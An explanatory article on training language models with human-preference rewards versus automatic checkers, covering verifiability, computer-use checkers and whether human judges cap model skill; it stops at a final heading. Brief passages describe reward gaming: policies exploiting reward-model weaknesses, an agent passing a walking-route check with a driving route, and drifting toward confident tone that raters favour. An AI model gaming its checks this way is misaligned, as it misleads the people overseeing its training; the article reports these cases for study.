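# Machine-refereed and human-refereed training tasks for language models, and the limits of human feedback

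## Scores from machines and scores from people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the program to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems. Verma (2026) notes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that an agent in these settings can take thousands of small steps in a simulator that is easy to reset. From about 2022, developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, used the method to make models follow instructions and write answers that people like. From late 2024 they also used it, on a much larger scale, to make models better at mathematics, programming and science problems.

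The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every answer it could write. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, and its *reward* is the score it receives. The *referee* is whatever produces that score. A task is *machine-refereed* if a program, simulator or measuring instrument scores the attempts without a person judging each one. A task is *human-refereed* if people score the attempts, either directly or through a model that has learned to predict their judgements.

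A competition mathematics problem is machine-refereed because a program can compare the answer with a correct number written down beforehand. So is a game of chess, because the rules determine who won. So is the control of a simulated power plant, where the simulator calculates the temperatures and fuel use that result from each valve setting, and a formula turns them into a score. An essay has no answer key, and two good essays on the same question may not share a sentence, so a reader has to judge them. Legal advice is harder still to score because its real test is a dispute that may arise years later or not at all, so in practice another lawyer reads it and forms an opinion. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe such work as having several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences.

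A single request can need both kinds of scoring. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but readers have to judge whether the poem is any good.

Much of what people ask language models to do falls on the human-refereed side, at least in one early count. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the requests that customers sent to an early OpenAI system. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle fairly well, made up about 18%. The count predates ChatGPT and has no category for programming, so today's mix will differ.

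A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each candidate token a probability. In Verma's account, a round of training starts with a batch of questions. The policy writes several complete answers to each question, which takes by far the longest, and the referee scores them. The trainer converts the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each answer did than a baseline. It then raises the probabilities of tokens in above-baseline answers and lowers those in the others. A cap, typically around 20%, limits how much one update can change any token's probability. The updated policy then answers the next batch.

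In this loop, the policy trains only on answers it wrote itself, and the score is the only information it gets about their quality. The update is computed the same way whether the score comes from a machine or a person. If either one mistakenly gives a bad answer a high score, the model becomes more likely to produce that answer.

### Training on human preferences

Suppose a language model is asked to explain opportunity cost. Scoring its reply means judging clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, as Lambert observes, and nobody knows how to write a formula for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead collects people's judgements and fits a model to them. The standard example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

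The contractors first wrote good answers themselves. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting policy that at least replied in the right form.

Comparisons came next, on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so this method gathers data efficiently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, points out that people also find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. One of its examples pairs two replies to a question about who is president of South Africa. The first was "Jacob Zuma". The second named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such posts change hands and that the user should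 check. The rater preferred the second. Training uses only that choice, not the rater's reasons, which may have been the correct name or the careful tone.

A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score, r, for an answer to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

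P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 0.5 probability of being the rater's choice. A lead of one point raises the probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points raises it to 0.95. The loss for each pair in the data is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the reward model puts that choice one point ahead and 1.31 if it puts it one point behind. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. The formula treats such disagreement as noise around one shared set of scores, though some of it presumably reflects real differences in taste.

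The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as Lambert shows. OpenAI had to set the zero by convention, and chose the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations. A reward of 2 therefore ranks an answer above those with lower scores, but doesn't show that it is correct. Lambert notes that the model can learn from a rater's choice even when all the answers in the comparison are wrong.

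In the last stage people leave the loop. The policy answers another 31,000 or so prompts that carry no human labels, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy. The quantity that training raises has two parts:

r(answer) − β × log(P_new(answer) / P_start(answer))

P_new is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, and P_start is the probability under the starting model. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times more likely than it was under the starting model loses 0.46 points. Training includes the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect fit to a limited set of comparisons. Liu and colleagues explain that without a restraint,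 the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better, a failure researchers call overoptimization.

The training method worked by the contractors' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time.

### Training on automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same loop but replaces the reward model with a program. In an example from Lambert, the task is to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The policy can write out its working in any form, but it puts the final answer in a box. The program extracts that number with a simple text search and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working.

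For code, the referee is usually a set of unit tests, which run the policy's program on inputs with known correct outputs. A function for the Fibonacci numbers, for example, has to return 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Some set-ups give partial credit for the share of tests passed, but a common and simpler rule gives a score of 1 only if every test passes.

Lambert was on the team that coined the term RLVR in its 2024 work on Tülu 3, a family of open models. The team first planned to use "ground truth" instead of "verifiable", but a checker can score answers even where no single true answer exists, as when many different programs pass the same tests. Updating a model based on whether its answers are right was already an old idea. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successful deployments of it, and the rest of the industry soon made it a priority.

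A widely used update rule for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO commonly finds its baseline with a second network, about as large as the policy, that predicts how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. The policy answers the same question several times, and the group supplies the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

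If two answers in a group of eight are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These eight values add to zero. If only one answer were right, it would get about +2.65, so a rare success on a hard question carries a lot of weight.

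If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent and calculate how often they occur. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of eight is silent with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is less than 1% for a question the policy gets right half the time, and 66% for one it gets right one time in twenty. They applied the formula to recorded success rates on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection and found that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. Verma met an extreme case in a first training run, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task at all. Even a flawless referee doesn't help in that case, because the policy can learn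 from the scores only if it sometimes succeeds.

The method also needs many scores. *DeepSeekMath* drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each one it used, so a single pass through all the questions would require about 9.2 million scores. According to Lambert, training on verifiable rewards can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. When the referee only has to compare two numbers, producing this many scores takes very little compute.

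### Why a reward model is still a human referee

GRPO works with any referee that outputs a number, and the original version in *DeepSeekMath* took its scores from a reward model. Suppose a reward model trained on human preferences gives eight essays scores between 2.01 and 2.04. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns these gaps into advantages about as large as those in the mathematics example. The policy then gets a strong update based on differences that a rater might not have noticed.

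A reward model runs unattended, as a checking program does, but its standard of quality is the one its raters applied. It can reproduce their preferences, but it has no independent source for correcting a blind spot they share. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of scoring by where the criterion comes from. In RLVR, human influence enters through the answer key or test suite that comes with each task. In preference-based training, human judgement passes into what they call a "reusable evaluator". They place this evaluator a step further from human supervision than direct rating, which is fair as a measure of labour, but the reward model still belongs with the raters because its standard comes from them.

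Some learned scorers also count as machine referees under the same test. In its comparison of training methods, *DeepSeekMath* trained the reward model on labels from a rule that checked final answers. The reward model is a neural network and can err, but its labels are based on an answer key rather than anyone's taste.

Human preference data also becomes less useful as training changes the model, because its answers grow less like the ones the raters compared. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it comes from a model closely related to the one being trained, which is one reason developers go back to their raters. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. OpenAI designed the InstructGPT procedure so that it could collect new comparisons of answers from the current best version of the model and train a new reward model on them.

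A reward model applies a limited number of human judgements to far more attempts than people could read. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a production training run. The median software-engineering attempt in it lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. A person who spent one minute on each rollout would need about 2,100 eight-hour days to review them all, and a minute is hardly enough to judge an hour and a half of engineering. The shortage of human reading time matters little where a test suite does the scoring.

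Faster scoring does not solve the separate problem of answers that are too hard for people to judge. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, which makes comparisons workable, but it is uncertain how far this ability extends. Yang and colleagues observe that once tasks approach or exceed expert level, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors.

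## Theory: which tasks a machine can score

Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished one. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes has to contain every digit from 1 to 9, so checking means reading 27 short lists and confirming that the printed digits haven't been changed. Solving takes far more work. A puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 blanks, which can be filled in 9⁵¹, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, ways, and the solver has to use logic to rule out nearly all of them.

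The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. It makes machine refereeing attractive because the referee can be a much simpler program than the policy it trains. Some tasks lack the gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Comparing remainders after division by nine is quicker and catches roughly eight in nine random errors, but being certain requires redoing the whole sum. Other proposals take far longer to check than to make. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can think up in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

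Complexity theory makes the sudoku case precise. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the question of whether a sudoku of any size has a solution, the certificate is a filled-in grid. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, including addition put as a yes-or-no question, so a problem in NP is not necessarily easier to check than to solve. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in NP, such as sudoku on very large grids, are outside P, but nobody has proved it. The diet question fits neither class, because settling it requires evidence about people's health over many years, which no computation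 on the proposal can supply.

Formal proof is the clearest case of easy checking. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A computer then checks every step, according to a company announcement quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n lines is a problem in NP, with the proof itself as the certificate. Without a length limit, no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, but checking a proof that someone has found is still routine.

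Language models show a similar gap when they do the checking themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' accuracy as checkers was high relative to their accuracy as solvers on sudoku, two sets of mathematics problems and 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. On tasks that depend on recalling facts, checking an answer required essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

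### Preparing a checker in advance

Unlike a completed sudoku, an answer to a competition mathematics problem, such as 204, does not show whether it is right. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking such an answer is almost as hard as working it out without the answer key, but trivial with it. Kim calls the key privileged information because the referee has it but could not produce it from the problem and the attempt alone.

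Wei calls this front-loading, because someone does the hard part of the checking before training starts. For a competition problem, a person works out the answer once and records it. For a programming task, a person writes the test suite, which checks programs only on the inputs it includes. For a theorem, someone translates the statement into the proof assistant's language, and if the translation is wrong, the software certifies valid proofs of the wrong theorem. For a power plant, engineers write equations for heat, pressure and flow, and the scores are only as accurate as those equations.

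Front-loading spreads human effort across many attempts, because an expert prepares the task once instead of judging each attempt. If the expert spends three hours on a task and the policy then attempts it 1,000 times, that is about 11 seconds of human work per attempt. Reading each attempt for 11 seconds would take the same total time, but would be useless for anything complicated.

Models can take over some of this preparation. *Veritas* (2026) uses AI agents to write checkers for tasks that lack them. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its checkers mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones. In training, rejecting correct solutions wastes attempts, but accepting wrong ones trains the model to produce them, as has happened with flawed test suites. *Veritas* measured how often its checkers agreed with official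 verdicts and has not yet tried them in training.

The preparation is harder for physical tasks. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to score robots, finds that the more available scoring methods are less credible. A model that scores video of a robot's attempt is easy to run on many tasks, but its error rate depends on the data used to build it, and measuring that rate is a separate job from building the model.

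Preparation also can't supply a standard that doesn't exist. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes this precise with a "reliability ceiling":

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If four outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits. A prompt that narrows them to two removes one bit, so R* is 0.5. If looking up a missing fact would remove the other bit, Majumdar calls the task ideally verifiable. Medical diagnosis is an example, since more tests can help. If the other bit depends on the reader's taste, the task is unverifiable and no added context can remove that uncertainty. Arithmetic and formal proof are fully verifiable, with R* equal to 1.

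Majumdar treats programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, because counting every possible output separately would make programming look far too uncertain. Novels can also be good in many different ways, but a machine cannot score them because readers have no agreed test for which ones are good.

### Verifier's law and the conditions for practice

Wei turns the asymmetry into a prediction he calls verifier's law. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

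- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the score tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: the score can rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei says that most benchmarks lack the last property because each answer is either right or wrong, but that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. He expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by generating and scoring candidate solutions.

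Low noise may matter less than its place on the list suggests. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e. A correct answer then earns 1 − e on average and an incorrect one earns e, a difference of 1 − 2e. If e is 0.2, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but still favours correct answers, so training needs more attempts but heads in the same direction. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which compared twelve candidate checkers on medical, financial and legal tasks, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. Consistent errors, however, can change what the model learns. For example, a checker that always favours long answers will train the model to write long answers. *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a referee's error into zero-mean noise and systematic bias, and warns that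 the bias can lead to overoptimization.

Wei's properties mostly describe how a task is checked. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, starts in *Verifiability* from whether a model can practise the task. The environment must be *resettable*, so that a new attempt can start; *efficient*, so that the model can make many attempts; and *rewardable*, so that an automated process can score each one. Karpathy contrasts hand-written software, which automated work that people could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping, with neural networks, which automate work that people can verify. For other tasks, he expects progress to depend on weaker means such as imitation, or on skills carrying over from tasks that a model can practise.

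In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a verifiable task can still be hard to train a model on. The task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel on a deterministic simulator that replays the same situation. For a programming task, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of the code. If they all tried to test the same checkout on Amazon's website, Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

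Patel's reason is that models learn very little from each attempt, so they need huge numbers of them. Group relative policy optimization gives another reason, because it compares the attempts in a group, which makes sense only if they all began from the same position. A founder who fails in March and succeeds in June has faced two different markets, so the difference between the results is weak evidence of which decisions helped. Patel includes businesses, court cases and election campaigns among the things no data centre can replay, and he doubts that skills from simulated tasks will carry over to them well enough.

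### Building a checker for computer use

Computer use means operating ordinary software through its screens, for instance to fill in an expense claim. A program can often check the result by inspecting files, databases and settings afterwards. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) explains why such tasks were nevertheless scarce. Each one needs an instruction, a working environment and a scoring program that are consistent, and making one by hand takes an expert hours. Live websites are unsuitable because they require logins, limit traffic and keep changing, so nobody can restore them to a known state.

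Wang and colleagues instead had AI agents build 94 mock copies of web applications. Each has an interface that lets a program load a chosen starting state, inspect it and reset it. A mail application, for example, can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Many attempts can share the same application, with each attempt's changes kept separate. The collection also includes 16 desktop programs, for a total of 110 environments and 32,112 tasks.

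For each task, one agent constructs the starting state and a completed state. Another writes the scoring program from the instruction and the two states, without access to the first agent's scripts. The separation matters because an agent that did both jobs would tend to check that its own construction steps had run, instead of checking that the task was complete. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on Tencent's computer-use agent, uses a similar division and states the basic requirement as a pair of equations:

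R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference completion) = 1

A policy could earn full marks by doing nothing if the checker returned 1 on the starting state, and a checker that returned 0 on the reference completion would reject work that its builders consider correct.

A checker can pass both tests and still be wrong. Suppose the instruction is to move the twelve March invoices into a new folder, and the checker only counts the files in that folder. It returns 0 at the start and 1 on the reference, but it would also accept any other twelve files. *UI-Mate* warns that the reference and the checker can share a blind spot of this kind, and adds two probes. One changes a correct result into a plausible wrong one, which the checker should reject. The other reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, which the checker should accept. Real attempts then expose further faults, so the builders repair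 the task and rerun all the tests.

Some parts of office work are hard to score with a program. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, checks an average of 27 points per task, mostly with programs. A language model judges qualities such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments account for 11.53% of the total score. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports a search for loopholes in the checks. In one example, the checker for a shortest walking route examines only the waypoints, so an agent could pass by submitting a driving route.

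### Ten tasks compared

The conditions sort tasks differently from a simple division into scientific and creative work:

| Task | What produces the score | Time to a score | Reset and parallel attempts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition answer | Comparison with an answer key | Under a second | Yes | Someone must solve the problem first |
| Formal proof | Proof assistant | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes | Someone must state the theorem correctly |
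| Code with tests | Test suite | Usually seconds to minutes | Yes | Tests cover only some behaviour |
| Chess | Rules of the game | End of the game | Yes | One result covers many moves |
| Simulated power plant | Simulator and a formula | Depends on the simulator's speed | Yes | The model may differ from the plant |
| Live power plant | Instruments and a formula | Seconds for temperature, years for wear | No | Mistakes damage equipment or hurt people |
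| Computer use | Program that inspects the final state | Seconds after the attempt | On copies of the software | Copies and checkers take work to build |
| Court case | Judge or jury | Months or years | No | Nobody can rerun the trial |
| Novel | Readers | Hours per reader | Writing yes, reading no | Good readers disagree |
| New business | Its accounts | Years | No | The market changes between attempts |

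An operating plant is machine-refereed, since instruments supply the numbers, but a policy cannot practise on it by trial and error. A business also produces results that an accountant can verify, but as Patel describes, each attempt takes years and happens once. A model can draft thousands of versions of a novel's chapter in parallel, but no program can determine which is best. Training has produced strong results in chess, plant control and formal proof where the simulator or checker was good.

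*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies criteria like these to 17,951 tasks from a database of US occupations. Language models rated how feasible reinforcement learning would be for each task, using eight dimensions, including verification, ease of simulation and speed of feedback. Tasks that need a body automatically scored zero. Power plant operators and railroad conductors came out higher than on older measures of exposure to AI, and chief executives and musicians came out lower.

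The index averages the eight ratings, each from 1 to 10, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100, so high ratings on some dimensions can offset a very low rating on another. A task rated 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on ease of simulation has a mean of 71/8 = 8.875 and an index of (8.875 − 1)/9 × 100 = 87.5. On Karpathy's or Patel's account, a task that nobody can simulate or reset should score close to zero however high its other ratings are. The rankings barely changed when a different language model did the rating, with correlations of about 0.97 between occupation scores. However, the index assumes that verification and simulation are important, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave validating it against observed automation to later work.

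### Deciding what to score

A simulator can calculate how much electricity a plant produced and how much carbon dioxide it emitted, but people have to decide how much electricity is worth giving up to avoid a tonne of emissions. Suppose one way of running the plant yields 100 megawatt-hours and 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and another yields 90 megawatt-hours and 30 tonnes. If the scoring formula credits $50 per megawatt-hour and charges $30 per tonne, the first scores 3,800 and the second 3,600. If it charges $80 per tonne, the first scores 1,800 and the second 2,100. The scores are equal at $50 per tonne. The calculations are correct at any of these prices, but the price people choose determines which way of running the plant the policy learns.

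The same question arises with wear, over a longer period. Changing output rapidly can earn money today but crack metal in ten years, so someone has to decide how much weight to give future repairs. Safety requires a different choice, between a penalty and a hard limit. With a penalty, enough extra output can make up for overheating, whereas crossing a hard temperature limit fails the whole attempt. Both this choice and where to set the limit are judgements about acceptable risk.

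Zhou and colleagues write this division into their reward for building video-game scenes:

U − λ₁φ₁ − λ₂φ₂ − …, provided that every hard check passes

U records whether a human reviewer accepts the scene. Each φ is a penalty the game engine computes, for example for overlapping objects, and each λ is the weight on that penalty. The engine can detect overlap but cannot measure whether a scene has the right mood, so the reviewer makes the final decision to accept it.

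Even a simple rule may fail to express what its author meant. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains agents to complete travel, banking and office tasks without breaking rules that a program enforces. It cautions that a verifiable reward is exact with respect to its conditions, "not to the author's intent", and recommends replaying a model's attempts through the checker before training. In its data, 71 training attempts completed the task but broke a rule. In 26 of them, the rules had wrongly refused a legitimate action.

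Karpathy's list of tasks suited to optimisation includes the time people spend watching videos. A computer can measure this perfectly, and a company might well want to maximise it, but a viewer who regrets spending an evening on videos may not agree that it was the right thing to score.

### Does the law hold?

Nobody has measured the proportionality that verifier's law claims. Verifiability and ease of training have no units, and the five properties have no weights. The law also exempts tasks that are impossible to solve, so a defender can always explain a failure by saying that the task is impossible or will be solved later.

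Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it means the sample contains few tasks that are hard to verify. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, raises the same concern in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, and that benchmark makers may pick fields where they expect progress soon.

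A comparison by Majumdar does include harder-to-verify work. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models' scores had bunched together, the best score was nearly perfect. Scores had also bunched on most writing benchmarks, but well below the maximum. The law predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because the writing benchmarks' judges are inconsistent, in which case no model could reach full marks however well it wrote.

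Computer use is a harder case for the law. METR compared fields by the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. In early 2025, this length was 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics and software, and 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Around that time, Epoch AI, a research institute, reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. People scored about 73%, and the tasks took them roughly two minutes. In an interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said he had expected models to be somewhat better at computer use by then, and called the shortfall a temporary lapse.

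"Slow" only partly describes progress in computer use. METR found that it was improving at about the same rate as the other fields but was about two years behind them. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a verified version of the older benchmark by mid-2026. It fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours, but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

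The delay has several possible causes. Patel himself mentions that models see less high-quality visual data early in training. METR (2026) points to poor perception, and the original OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But there was a similar lag on the WebArena benchmark, which gives models the text structure of web pages. On the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents handled individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived midway and seldom checked their work.

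*CUA-Gym* is the most direct evidence that a shortage of replayable environments also held the field back. Training on its tasks raised a smaller model's score on the verified OSWorld benchmark from 54.5% to 62.1% and a larger model's from 62.2% to 72.6%. Wang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80 helped more than making more attempts in the same environments. Their mock applications appeared a month before Patel's essay, which predicted that computer use would improve quickly once AI could build such copies. The result supports his extra condition and weakens the simple form of the law, because the tasks were already checkable.

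Image generation poses the opposite challenge to the law, because it advanced quickly although people judge the results. This is partly because a person can compare two pictures at a glance, which meets Wei's requirement that checking take a few seconds. His examples of easy checking include a layperson trying out a website, so a task can be verifiable in his sense and still be human-refereed. Image models also learn largely by imitating existing pictures, which requires no referee. Zhou and colleagues contrast the billions of images or more available for such training with about ten million objects in the largest curated 3D collection. With enough examples, a field can therefore advance a long way before the quality of its referee matters. A person looking quickly can easily miss the weaknesses that Zhou and colleagues find in generated video, such as broken physical laws and details that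 don't line up.

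## Theory: whether a human judge sets a ceiling

Suppose a tax lawyer compares pairs of memos from a model that is getting better at tax law. Early on, one memo often misses a relevant rule, and the lawyer prefers the other. Later, both memos cover every rule the lawyer knows, but one also deals with a problem that only a better lawyer would notice. The two look equally good to this lawyer, who picks more or less at random. A reward model that learns from such choices gives both memos the same score, so training does not favour the better one.

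The ceiling argument is that training follows differences in score, so improvement stops when the judge can no longer tell outputs apart. Bradley-Terry scores and GRPO both rely on such differences. Liu and colleagues add that comparisons can identify only those features of an answer that affect differences in reward. If every memo the lawyer saw had the same weakness, no one could tell from the data how valuable it would be to fix it.

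In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that also accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative error of the right one. The models improved at first, but by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost everything, which left little to learn from. Accuracy levelled off below that of models trained with an exact checker. When the checker was changed to allow errors in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but training ended with worse results, apparently because the scores pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

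When the judge is a person, training probably keeps changing the policy after it reaches the ceiling. The lawyer still has to choose a memo even when she can't tell which has the better legal analysis, and she may go by tidier headings or a more confident tone. The policy then keeps shifting toward those features after it has stopped getting better at tax law.

### Foresight and difficulty

Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human raters usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underappreciate. They object to *prejudgement*, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They favor *grounded rewards*, which measure those consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or tensile strength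 for a program that designs materials.

Medical experts have sometimes misjudged treatments before trials tested them. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. A cardiologist rating a model's advice a few years earlier might well have marked down an answer that advised withholding these drugs.

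People can also supply grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton give the example of someone who eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, and they expect this feedback to be more useful than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Both the taster and the expert are human referees, but only the expert has to predict how the cake will turn out. The ceiling therefore comes more from the judge's limited foresight than from the judge being human. Judging by results is practical for cakes but much less so for legal strategies, whose results arrive too late to train on.

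Silver and Sutton also need a way to choose what to measure. They suggest a neural network that combines signals to fit the user's goal. The user's reported satisfaction can then correct the network over time. Human judgement is still the final authority, though the user now reports on results. A user who feels healthier while a disease progresses unnoticed would mistakenly report an improvement.

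Leike (2023), who worked on the problem at OpenAI, draws the argument as a graph in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The difficulty of the tasks that models can take on rises as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross, because raters who are good enough today will then be judging tasks too hard for them to evaluate reliably.

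OpenAI tried to study what happens when a model becomes more capable than its human judge by using a small model in place of the human. The small model labelled examples, and a larger model trained on those labels. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that the larger model outperformed the small one on ordinary language tasks, but barely did so on reward modelling. He calls this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, and expects RLHF to leave strong models performing well below their ability. He also says that the experiment is only an analogy, since people differ from small models, and that in 2024 raters could usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer was good.

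### Three replies and what they assume

The first reply is that Wei's asymmetry of verification holds for human judges too. Leike mentions sports, where it is easier to see who is playing well than to play well, and smartphones, which buyers can choose between without being able to build one. If a task has this asymmetry, the ceiling is what raters can recognise, which may be far above what they can produce. There are exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to work out whether a scribble is your signature.

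The reply holds only if quality is visible in the output and the judge knows what to look for. A chess spectator who could not find one good move can still see who won, because the rules define winning, but would struggle to judge a single move from the middle of the game. The doctors of the 1980s could easily recognise a drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats, but it took a clinical trial for them to learn that this was the wrong test.

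A second reply is that many judgements together can be better than any one of them. If nine raters each choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Even if each rater is right only 55% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 84% of the time. The ceiling is therefore the point where raters as a group do no better than chance, rather than the point where an individual rater stops feeling sure. Near that point, pooling takes many more judgements. A majority that is right 95% of the time takes about 270 independent judgements if each is right 55% of the time, and about 6,800 if each is right 51% of the time. A reward model can pool evidence from many prompts, so these judgements don't all have to be of the same pair of answers.

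Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. If the 101 raters were each right only 45% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 84% of the time, and adding more raters would make it worse. Shared errors can also make a panel much less informative than its size suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty referees, reports that nine leading AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. How strongly human raters' errors correlate depends on the raters and the task.

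The third reply is that a learner can surpass its teachers. *Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) trained a network to predict the moves in chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and the network played at around 1,500. The paper explains this as a form of averaging. If weak players make different mistakes and their most common move is usually decent, a network that always plays the move it gives the highest probability avoids many individual blunders. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity in the games. The result also concerns imitation, since nobody scored the network's moves. And a rating of 1,500 is far below the level of AlphaZero, which learned from the results of its own games.

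### A referee that makes mistakes

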